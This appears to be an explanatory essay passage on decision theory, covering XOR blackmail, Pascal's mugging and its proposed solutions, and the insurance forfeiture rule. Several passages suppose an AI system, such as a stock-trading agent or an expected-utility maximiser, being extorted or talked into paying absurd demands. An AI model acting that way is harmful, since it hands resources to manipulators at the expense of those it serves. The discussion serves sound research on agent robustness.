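| Policy | If the house is sound | If the house has termites | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | 1,000,000p |
| Pay | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) |

If p is 0.01, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990. Levinstein and Soares's formula would give $11,000 for paying, because it includes the $1,000 even for payers with termites, who never get the letter. Refusing costs less on either calculation.

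Suppose the predictor considers a thousand owners who would pay and a thousand who would refuse, and ten in each group have termites. He writes to the 990 payers without termites and collects $990,000. He also writes to the ten refusers with termites, who give him nothing. His choice of whom to write to makes paying look like perfect protection against termites. Among the people with letters, none of the payers has termites and all of the refusers do.

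In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an email exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares explains the case another way. There seem to be four possibilities, since the letter may or may not come and the house may or may not have termites. Because the predictor is accurate, only two of these can happen, and which two depends on whether the owner would pay. The letter comes only with termites if she would refuse, and only without them if she would pay. She is therefore deciding whether to spend $1,000 to make the letter come in the worlds where her house has no termites.

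### Larger demands and less accurate predictors

An EDT agent that has read the letter will pay any sum below $1,000,000, however unlikely the termites were beforehand. Soares and Fallenstein used much larger sums in the original version of the problem, which they called evidential blackmail. In their version, an AI system that trades stocks has heard rumours of a scandal that would force a company's head to resign. It gives the scandal a 0.4% chance and would lose $150 million if the rumours were true. An honest researcher who has the system's source code learns whether the rumours are true, and asks for $100 million under the same rule as the termite letter.

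An EDT system pays, because it would rather learn that it had lost $100 million than $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, although in another scenario from the same paper it recommends paying this researcher $100 million once he has released his virus.

| Possible loss | Its probability | Demand | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termites, $1,000,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,990 |
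| Termites, $1,000,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $10,000 | $505,000 |
| Scandal, $150 million | 0.4% | $100 million | $600,000 | $100.2 million |

With the original termite letter, a policy of paying is only about 10% more expensive than refusing, which may be why the mistake seems forgivable. In the stock market case, it is 167 times as expensive. The demander collects from a payer only when the disaster hasn't happened, so he profits most by choosing a disaster that is terrible but very unlikely. He needs no connection to it and could write about any misfortune that his victim fears and he can investigate.

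In mechanical blackmail, refusing was the better policy only if the blackmailer's error rate was below about 0.1%, because a letter sent by mistake could ruin a refuser. A mistaken termite letter does a refuser no harm, so refusing is better however often the predictor errs. An EDT agent, however, pays even a poor predictor. Suppose the predictor follows his rule using a forecast that may be wrong, and the letter says so. If the chance of termites is 1% and the demand is $1,000, an EDT agent pays when the forecast is a little over 51% accurate.

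### Choosing before the letter comes

An EDT agent that chose its policy before the letter came would refuse to pay. At that point, its choice of policy is no evidence about termites, which have probability p either way, so a policy of paying only adds an expense. At p = 0.01, the agent would spend up to $990 to bind itself to refuse.

The agent changes its mind because the letter depends on two otherwise unrelated things, the state of the house and the owner's answer. Something similar happens if a college admits only applicants who are clever or athletic. The two qualities may be unrelated among all applicants, but an admitted student who isn't athletic must be clever. Refusing to train still wouldn't make anyone cleverer. In the same way, once the owner knows that the letter has come, her answer is evidence about the termites but has no effect on them.

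In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant says that XOR blackmail separates EDT from CDT when the agents update on what they see, but that updateless versions of the two are hard to separate. An example that separated them would need an agent that doesn't form its beliefs in the ideal way probability theory prescribes. Garrabrant adds that all agents are like this, so the question of whether the updateless versions differ remains.

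Parfit's distinction between a rational disposition and a rational act suggests that the EDT agent's willingness to bind itself may not show that paying later is wrong. Discussing Newcomb's problem, Schwarz adds that binding yourself turns your future self into an automaton with no decision to make. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 essay about other puzzles, argues that an EDT agent that has had no chance to commit itself can choose only among its present acts, and so has no reason to decide as though it didn't know what it knows.

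By this argument, an owner who reads the letter without having made a commitment isn't inconsistent when she pays. But the argument doesn't show that paying is wise. CDT agents also update on the letter and choose only among present acts, and they refuse to pay.

### Can an evidentialist avoid paying?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed is a prominent defender of EDT. In a review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute over EDT as being about whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news. The two usually go together. Ahmed regards EDT as the simpler theory because using it doesn't require knowing what causes what. Its opponents therefore have to find a case where causal knowledge leads to a better decision, and XOR blackmail looks like one.

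A common defence of EDT denies that it gives the bad advice. In the case where a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Ellery Eells argued that a smoker can already feel the desire, the "tickle". Smoking then tells him nothing more about the lesion, so EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doesn't help in the termite case. An owner who knows her own desires perfectly will still pay, because the letter depends on what she does rather than on an urge she could notice beforehand. They say that ratification, a requirement that the agent still prefer its choice after learning what it has chosen, doesn't help either. An EDT agent that knows it is going to pay still prefers to pay. It refuses only if it is so sure of refusing that it gives paying a probability of zero, and then it can't evaluate paying at all.

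*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) considers a predictor who forecasts by simulating the owner. She then can't tell whether she is real or simulated, which brings her reasoning closer to that of an updateless agent.

Whether she refuses depends on how she updates. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which the owner reads the letter, and the simulated owner cares about the real one's money. If she rules out only worlds where nobody reads the letter, she rules out none, because the simulation reads it in every world. The chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, so she refuses. But she might give more weight to worlds that contain more readers, a rule that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats as defensible. If she would pay, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites, which puts the chance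 of termites at about 0.5%. If she would refuse, the numbers are reversed and the chance is about 2%. Paying then appears to save her nearly $14,000 on average, even after the $1,000 payment, so she still pays.

### Defending the payment

An evidentialist can also accept that EDT recommends paying and argue that this is right. Ahmed (2021) holds in *Evidential Decision Theory* that we make better decisions by thinking about what our choices reveal instead of what they cause. The standard objection comes from David Lewis, who wrote in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) report Ahmed's reply in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. He answers that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend tampering with our beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem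 fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend that, and the owner who pays isn't deceiving herself, since she believes that her house is sound and it is.

Evidentialists have another argument from Newcomb's problem, where they ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. The question seems to favour EDT here too if we compare only owners who have read the termite letter, since payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Among all owners, though, payers have termites just as often as refusers do and are $990 poorer on average.

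An evidentialist could reply that we should compare only people who have the same information. EDT uses this standard consistently, which is why an EDT agent takes both boxes when it can see the million. I don't think the standard rescues the argument from wealth, though. The predictor decides who gets the letter partly by predicting how they would respond, so the comparison leaves out payers with termites. This makes paying look profitable, even though paying does nothing to protect a house from termites.

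Some evidentialists may doubt that they will ever meet such a predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they also offer a case that requires only self-knowledge. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes in his cell on two occasions. Each flash is either red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. The captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

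If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light may be one he has already paid for, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided he cares much more about torture than about a dollar. But the coin lands tails half the time whether he pays or not. Paying only adds false alarms, which make each red light less worrying.

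The result partly depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which flash he is seeing. On one view, all he learns from the red light is that at least one flash is red, and the chance of torture is the same whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dependence by making one flash bright and the other dim, in an order decided by a second coin, so that he never has the same experience twice. The chance of torture is then about 87% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, and they say all the major views give these figures.

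They accept that a ratification requirement would plausibly stop EDT from paying in John's case, but they are sceptical of such requirements because these sometimes forbid every available act. Choosing a policy in advance would work for both John and the homeowner, since neither policy is evidence about the coin or the termites. But an evidentialist who always reasoned this way would have to accept its other consequences, including handing over $100 in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails.

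## Pascal's mugger, whose claims grow with each refusal

The sender of the termite letter relied on a reputation for honesty. Someone without that reputation can try to make up for it by claiming that more is at stake. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

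The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many 3s in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But take a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this fraction would still give more or less 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that assigned the threat even this probability, and valued every life equally, would expect to save an unimaginable number of people by handing over five dollars.

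The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise in his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to take Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and bring back double the money the next day. When Pascal refuses, the mugger offers ten times as much. Pascal refuses again, but admits that there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man keeps his word. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what is in the wallet. At those odds, the offer would be worth 20 livres on average, twice what Pascal would hand over. Pascal answers that he gave those odds for a smaller promise, and that he doubts the man has 20,000 livres.

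So the mugger claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values each extra day of happy life as much as the one before, without limit, and the wallet is worth one such day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore be an even trade. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

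Paying is both a cause of the better outcome and evidence for it, so CDT and EDT agents that accept these probabilities and utilities will pay. Most proposed solutions therefore change the probabilities or the utilities instead of the decision theory.

### How fast the probability has to fall

Pascal kept his wallet as long as he lowered his odds whenever the promise grew, but lost it after he committed to one probability for any promise, however large. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) reports a similar reply by the philosopher Peter Baumann, that the probability of the mugger's honesty should fall as the promise rises. The table shows how fast it must fall. Each column starts from odds of 10⁻¹⁶ for a promise of 10¹⁶ days and gives the expected value of the promise in days. Pascal should pay whenever that value is above 1.

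| Days promised | Probability stays the same | Falls with the square root of the promise | Falls in step with the promise | Falls with the square of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10²⁴ | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Adding zeros to the promise helps the mugger only if the probability that he will keep it falls more slowly than the promise grows, in which case he can always win by adding enough of them.

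The 2010 essay objects that Baumann's reply gives no reason for the probability to fall so fast. The mugger would produce all the days by the same magic, and if the magic is real, 10¹⁸ days need not be harder to produce than 10¹⁶. One reader replied that the probability does depend on what the mugger promises. Someone who gave him one chance in 10³⁰ of delivering on any promise would still expect him to perform an easy card trick. The author answered that an ordinary card trick needs no magic, and that a card trick done by magic would be as unlikely as before. A very large promise is also some evidence of lying, since a liar can name any figure. But for Baumann's reply to work, the promise would have to become a hundred times less credible every time the mugger added two zeros.

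A standard way to assign probabilities makes the problem worse. It halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit (a one or a zero) in the shortest computer program that describes it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calculates that a story that takes 332 bits starts with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is enough to offset a claim to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. Offsetting a claim about a googolplex (1 followed by a googol zeros) lives would take more than a googol bits, yet "googolplex" takes only a few more bits to specify than "googol". Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ days is too small to show the difficulty, because the probability that a random person has the powers the mugger claims could well be below 10⁻¹⁸.

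The difficulty also arises without a mugger. If the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, an agent's expected utility, summed over every hypothesis, doesn't converge to a finite value. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI system that calculated this way. A person can dismiss the stranger's claim and walk away, but a program that simply maximises expected utility has no separate check for absurd results.

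### Pascal's probability function and the many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He refuses to give one probability for every promise and instead gives a function. The chance that the mugger delivers x days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by x shows that any single promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. To value the offer before he hears it, Pascal also has to guess which promise is coming, and he gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2ˣ. The offer is then worth

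Σ n / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000)), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

or about two billionths of a day. He keeps his wallet.

The mugger beckons, and his Boss steps into the alley. Whenever he is going to promise x days, the mugger explains, 2ˣ others like him will silently promise the same. Each term of the sum now has an extra factor of 2ⁿ on top, which cancels the 2ⁿ underneath and leaves

Σ n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

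For large n, each term is close to a millionth of a day, so the sum passes one day after a little over a million terms and grows without limit. Pascal protests that the story about the helpers has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but dividing every term by that number still leaves the sum infinite.

Pascal can stop the sum from growing by using a function that falls exponentially, such as 1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)). Even with all the helpers, the offer is then worth about 0.00000005 days. The mugger asks why Pascal didn't use this function in the first place, and what he will do when he hears of still greater powers. Pascal has to admit that he chose it only to protect his wallet. He could refuse to assign probabilities to the mugger's claims, but then he would need to explain why he assigns them to other things.

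The sum resembles the St. Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and doubles the prize for every head. The average prize is infinite, although players usually win very little. Hiller and Hasan think the mugging is the deeper problem. A gambler can refuse to play because no casino has unlimited money, but the mugging works as long as there is a slight chance that the mugger's powers are real. He doesn't even have to be present, since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly making the same offer.

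A stranger then suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal can see no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger's offer had led him to consider one remote possibility and overlook the other. Hiller and Hasan conclude that Pascal may ignore a remote possibility if he realises that the opposite choice carries an equally likely and equally valuable one. They don't allow him to ignore small risks in general. For example, driving a car slightly raises the chance of harm to the climate, and no equal chance of benefit offsets it.

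This adapts a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God. Critics answer that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine one who rewards disbelief. Yudkowsky had already argued that this reply doesn't work against the mugger. Infinite rewards cancel easily because they are supposedly all the same size, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, so the mugger's promise is at least weak evidence about what will happen if we pay him.

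With Bostrom's figures, the match has to be fairly close. If Pascal's chance of receiving 10¹⁸ days is 10⁻¹⁶ when he pays, and more than 1% lower when he refuses, he should pay. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days, a difference of one part in 100 trillion is enough. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of possibilities than from the other. They add that a Boss with unlimited powers would be unlikely to want his wallet, so the demand counts against the story. This is a good reason to doubt the mugger, but it doesn't show that the two sides match exactly, and only an exact match would justify refusing however large the promise grows.

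### Changing the utilities or the probabilities

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to put an upper bound on utility. Suppose nothing can be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days. At odds of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's offer is then worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, whatever he promises. The bound has to be fairly low, though, because if it were 10²⁰ days, Bostrom's offer would look almost as good as before.

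A low upper bound on utility makes an agent nearly indifferent between very large benefits. Suppose an agent values saving n lives at n / (n + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. Saving 100 billion people is worth 0.990 and saving a trillion is worth 0.999. The agent would therefore rather save 100 billion people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving a trillion. Many people would accept such a limit on the value of their own happiness, but the limit is harder to defend when the agent is choosing for others.

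The bound has a stranger drawback if it applies to the total value of everything that ever happens. The better life was in ancient Egypt, the closer the world already is to the bound, and the less a further gain is worth today. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) lists this dependence on remote events among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain is better than the certainty of a modest one.

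Another approach, suggested by the economist Robin Hanson, is to assign a very low probability to anyone being in a unique position to affect a great many others. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful can be solely responsible for the fate of the rest, so a person picked at random has roughly one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of being one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The probability falls in proportion to the number of lives the mugger names, so a claim without evidence has an expected value of about one life, however large that number is.

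But saving one life in expectation for five dollars is still a bargain. An agent could also offer the mugger a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people, and by the same calculation that would save one life in expectation too. Yudkowsky therefore adds the leverage penalty to the complexity penalty, so that large claims are worth less than one expected life and the agent's total expected utility stays finite.

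The main problem with the leverage penalty is that an agent may be unable to believe a true claim despite strong evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the agent refuses because it puts the probability at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, which fills with blue fire, but the agent still refuses. To be persuaded, it would need more than a googol bits of evidence, far more than a human brain could take in. A few days later, a colleague shows the agent simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. The agent has to reject the equations, because if they were true, people alive today could affect all those lives.

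The penalty is less rigid if the agent updates in the usual way. Suppose the agent is a billion times more likely to see the torn sky if the mugger is telling the truth. Seeing it then raises the agent's probability a billionfold, and its expected gain rises from one life to a billion. The agent pays the five dollars, and it would value the payment equally if the mugger had claimed 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky likes this behaviour but is uneasy about an agent that pays while remaining almost certain that the money does no good. In his own version, the agent sees the sky open and concludes that its original probability must have been a mistake. The mugger can't get the same result by asking the agent to imagine the sky opening.

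*what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an agent "dogmatic" if it is extremely confident from the start that such claims are false. One participant thinks this confidence is still the most promising justification for refusing to pay, although such an agent might keep taking some long-shot gambles.

An agent could instead ignore any probability below some cutoff. This disposes of the mugger, but Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out a technical flaw. Suppose he is very likely to knock Pascal out in about 10 seconds. He might do it in 10 seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these possibilities has a tiny probability. If Pascal ignored every one of them, he would stay where he was. He can avoid this by treating them as one event before he applies the cutoff, but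 then what he ignores depends on how he groups the possibilities. Under Hiller and Hasan's own rule, Pascal should back away, because doing so makes every one of these possibilities less likely. Where the cutoff should be is also unclear, and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) notes that this question has received comparatively little discussion.

A cutoff also rules out some gambles that seem well worth taking. Kaczmarek compares two gambles in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. In one, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell if you give him your pocket change. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and will release it for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second, even if the two had the same expected value.

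Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our understanding of the world, whereas the spell would force us to abandon it. An agent may therefore ignore outlandish outcomes, but not outcomes that are merely unlikely. This rule has to allow for scientific uncertainty. If a device would destroy the world under one theory of quantum gravity but do nothing under its rival, an agent shouldn't switch it on just because the rival theory makes the danger look absurd. Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if the agent gives a very low combined probability to all the models of the world in which it happens. This still requires a cutoff, but for the probability of models instead of events.

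The rule also doesn't help against a mugger whose story is realistic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) describes one who appeals to research on human extinction. This mugger argues, without invoking magic, that our everyday actions could, with an extremely low probability, affect whether humanity survives to have an enormous future. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these effects have equally likely opposites, but say they reject Balfour's conclusion for reasons beyond the scope of their article.

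### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Any agent who resists the mugger must answer an argument that proceeds by small steps. Suppose Pascal is certain of one extra happy day. It seems he should accept a 1% cut in that probability if the prize became ten times as large. Each further step cuts the remaining probability by 1% and multiplies the prize by ten again. After 3,666 steps, his chance of getting anything is 10⁻¹⁶, the same chance he gave the mugger of keeping his promise. If he refuses to end up there, he must reject some step along the way, or else prefer each gamble to the one before without preferring the last to the first. If he rejects a step, he must reject it however large the prize, since otherwise he could continue with larger prizes.

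Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends people who reject fanaticism. Barrett says that some arguments against them work only against less plausible versions of their view, and that others raise difficulties that fanatics face too.

Christian Tarsney takes a position in between. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that no agent can avoid fanaticism in every case while keeping three plausible principles: its preferences must not be circular, it must meet a minimal requirement to prefer what is better, and it must be possible to make any outcome better or worse. Showing that an agent must be fanatical takes more contentious premises. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, Pascal could rationally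 keep his wallet even if the mugger's arithmetic is correct.

### Refusing to reward larger numbers

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz does not lower the probability of the mugger's claim, but asks who will turn up to demand money if people pay. Mowshowitz's *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) starts from the scenario in which the sky tears open above the alley. Before the sky opens, Mowshowitz thinks the chance that the stranger has the powers he claims is much higher than five in a googolplex, so paying has an enormous expected value. Mowshowitz still refuses at that point, but pays once the sky has opened.

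The mugger's claim is now more probable, but Mowshowitz doesn't think this is the main reason to pay. Even with the sky on fire, one is more likely to be dreaming, hypnotised or insane than to be hearing the truth. He gives more weight to who could profit from the payment. Anybody can tell a story about a googolplex lives, so a person who pays on hearing one gives every liar a reason to tell it. Tearing open the sky costs more than the five dollars it would bring in, and someone who can do it has easier ways to get money. A policy of paying only after such a display therefore doesn't create an opportunity for anyone else.

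Mowshowitz compares this with ordinary robbery. Muggers carry guns because people give money to someone with a gun. If people also gave money to someone with a banana, muggers would use bananas. An FDT agent takes this into account, whereas a CDT agent considers only the effects of handing over this particular five dollars.

By the same reasoning, an agent should not treat a claim about 3↑↑↑↑3 lives differently from one about 3↑↑↑3 lives if its only evidence for the number is that somebody said it. Otherwise people can get more out of the agent just by saying larger numbers. This rule doesn't apply to figures the agent can check. If the arithmetic behind a conservation project is sound, saving 20,000 birds should matter much more than saving 2,000. The difference should matter less if a pamphlet's designer picked the number. Mowshowitz would apply the rule to one's own estimates too, since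 people who reward themselves for finding important projects will be tempted to write down larger exponents.

Mowshowitz adds that claims of enormous influence are usually less likely to be true, which is another reason for an agent to discount them. But an agent should sometimes care more about a project when it learns that the project would do more good.

People's insensitivity to large numbers may be a crude form of the same protection, since a claim about ten thousand children in need is more likely to be invented than a claim about one. One reader doubted this, because donors already give less for two children than for one, and our ancestors can't have met many people quoting huge figures. Mowshowitz replied that our ancestors heard claims about two people all the time, and that a general defence against exaggeration would start with numbers that small.

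Another reader thought there was little to defend against, because people don't go around claiming to control the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others, and few would bother for five dollars. Someone worried about attracting liars could also pay until the demands became too frequent or too large. But Mowshowitz thought there was at least a one in ten chance that somebody would try the trick on him within the year, for fun. And as the reader conceded, someone who valued 3↑↑↑3 lives in proportion to their number would never stop paying muggers, because the tiny chance that one of them was genuine would outweigh everything else.

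That concession leads to the most serious objection to the policy, which is that muggers can claim stakes large enough to outweigh the harm of encouraging them. All the harm that Mowshowitz describes happens in the ordinary world. If Pascal becomes known as someone who pays, liars can take his wallet again and again, but they can never take more than he has. Suppose everything he will ever own is worth 10,000 happy days. At odds of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10²¹ days is worth 100,000 days on average, so he should pay even if it costs him everything. If paying attracts more liars and the odds fall by another factor of a thousand, the mugger can make up for it by promising a thousand times as many days.

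One of Mowshowitz's answers is that the harm from paying extends beyond the ordinary world. If magicians who run simulations exist, there may be countless people in other worlds who reason as Pascal does and so make the same decision. They can't all be in a position to save 3↑↑↑3 people. The magicians' own civilisation might never have built its simulations if its members had spent their time mugging one another with such stories. Paying could then do astronomical harm as well as astronomical good. The two are comparable, but the answer doesn't show which is greater, so it has the same weakness as the reply about many muggers.

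The other main answer relies on a policy the agent chose in advance. Before meeting any mugger, Mowshowitz gave almost no weight to the possibility of a genuine one who would offer a googolplex lives without evidence, and a great deal to liars and lunatics, so the best policy was to refuse. Hearing someone make the claim greatly raises its probability, because a person with limited computing power can't hold such extreme odds consistently. But Mowshowitz doesn't think the agent should abandon a policy it had good reason to choose, unless the new evidence reveals a mistake in its reasoning. A UDT agent would act the same way, because it never re-evaluates its policy using the later odds.

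This defence is coherent, but it works only if the earlier odds were as low as about one in a googolplex. If they were one in a quadrillion, the policy of paying would already have looked better before the mugger arrived. Mowshowitz calls the leverage penalty a crude hack, yet the defence depends on starting probabilities at least as low as the penalty would give. He partly acknowledges this when he adds that careful use of Bayes' rule often produces something like a leverage penalty anyway. The policy also explains why the agent should wait for costly evidence, and why it can then pay without first becoming convinced that the mugger is honest.

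### Why a policy of ignoring threats isn't enough

According to the 2010 essay, Yudkowsky's version of the problem disappears for anyone who commits to ignoring threats and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. The stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. If he has the power to do it and knows that you never pay, he has no reason to threaten you, so your policy of refusing doesn't sacrifice anyone.

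The same policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal a reward instead of threatening him. If the mugger is genuine, he will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet, and a Pascal who is known to refuse will never get them. By the first section's test, the threat is extortion because you are better off if others expect you to refuse, while a genuine promise is a trade. Pascal needs a different reason to refuse the offer, such as a bound on his utility or a very low probability that the offer is real.

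Even the threat is harder to dismiss than the essay suggests, because some people might carry it out against someone who refuses. The stranger may have wrongly predicted that you would pay, or he may enjoy killing. In mechanical blackmail, refusing was the better policy only if the blackmailer's error rate was below roughly the demand divided by the threatened loss. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, you could not know that anyone predicts that accurately.

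But paying doesn't guarantee anyone's safety either. One of Yudkowsky's first readers remarked that the stranger might take the five dollars and kill the people anyway. Let a be the chance that someone with real powers threatens a person who refuses, and suppose he always carries out the threat. Let b be the chance that he threatens a person who pays, and r the chance that he then kills the people regardless. If N lives are at stake, refusing costs a × N lives on average and paying costs b × r × N. Refusing is therefore better if

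a < b × r,

and N has dropped out. If payers attract 1,000 times as many genuine threats as refusers, and one threat in 100 ends in killing despite the payment, a policy of paying costs ten times as many lives. The stranger can't change this by naming a larger number, unless the number also changes a, b or r.

When the mugger promises a reward, its size still affects the calculation. A policy of paying may bring Pascal a thousand liars for every genuine offer, but each liar takes only a wallet, while the reward from the genuine offer can be as large as the mugger chooses.

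## Losses that the claimant exaggerates or brings about

Pascal's mugger can name any number because nobody can check it. An insurer can usually check a claim, but checking costs money, so some claimants exaggerate their losses and hope the insurer won't check. Suppose burglars take £10,000 worth of goods from a policyholder's house. She claims £13,000 by adding a £3,000 camera she never owned, and the insurer finds out. How much should it pay her?

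One answer is £10,000, because that is what she lost. A Scottish court took this view in 1899, according to the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). Since the 1860s, English courts have instead applied the forfeiture rule, under which she should get nothing, not even for the goods the burglars really took.

### What an exaggerated claim is worth

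Let L be the real loss, C the sum claimed and d the chance that the insurer detects the exaggeration. An honest claimant receives L. If the insurer pays the real loss whenever it detects exaggeration, a dishonest claimant receives on average

dL + (1 − d)C = L + (1 − d)(C − L).

This is never less than L, so exaggerating can gain her money and can't cost her any. Under the forfeiture rule she receives (1 − d)C on average, so exaggerating pays only if

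d < 1 − L/C.

If the real loss is £10,000, claiming £13,000 is profitable on average when the chance of detection is below 23%, and claiming £20,000 is profitable when it is below 50%. The table gives the average payment in each case, compared with the £10,000 an honest claimant would get.

| Chance of detection | Claims £13,000, gets the real loss if caught | Claims £13,000, gets nothing if caught | Claims £20,000, gets the real loss if caught | Claims £20,000, gets nothing if caught |
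|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £12,700 | £11,700 | £19,000 | £18,000 |
| 30% | £12,100 | £9,100 | £17,000 | £14,000 |
| 50% | £11,500 | £6,500 | £15,000 | £10,000 |
| 80% | £10,600 | £2,600 | £12,000 | £4,000 |

The limit 1 − L/C is the invented share of the claim. To make exaggeration unprofitable, the insurer must pay an exaggerated claim with probability below L/C. The same calculation applies to graded refusal of an unfair offer.

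These figures treat every pound as equally valuable, but a person who has just lost her belongings may badly need the money. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth and she has £20,000 left after the burglary, the limits fall from 23% and 50% to about 19% and 42%.

Richards, in *The Forfeiture Rule and Deterrence*, describes a real claimant, Galloway, who forfeited about £16,000 for genuine losses because he had also falsely claimed £2,000 for a computer. The false part was 11% of his claim, so the lie was a bad bet unless he thought the chance of detection was below 11%.

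The forfeiture rule best deters small lies about large losses. Someone who adds £3,000 to a genuine loss of £100,000 gains on average only if the chance of detection is below 3%. Bigger lies are probably easier to detect, and the rule can deter them too if the chance of detection rises at least as fast as the invented share of the claim. But someone who invents a whole burglary has no genuine claim to forfeit. The Supreme Court acknowledges that the rule adds nothing in that case, since the insurer would owe nothing anyway. Deterring that person takes a further penalty, such as prosecution.

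### The law since 2015

Parliament put the forfeiture rule into statute in section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, which governs contracts made after 12 August 2016. If a policyholder makes a fraudulent claim, the insurer doesn't have to pay it and can recover anything already paid towards it. The insurer can also treat the policy as having ended at the time of the fraudulent act and keep the premiums, but it must still cover losses that happened before that act. In an example from the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, a policyholder makes a genuine claim in January and adds an invented loss in March, so the insurer can end the policy from March. i-law's *Fraudulent Claims*, a practitioners' text reviewed in September 2025, confirms that a policyholder who exaggerates a claim still forfeits any genuine part of it.

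Losing the policy makes exaggeration riskier. If detection costs the claimant a further S pounds, because she has to find new cover or nobody will insure her, exaggerating pays only if d is below (C − L)/(C + S). If S is £5,000, the limits for the two claims fall to 17% and 40%.

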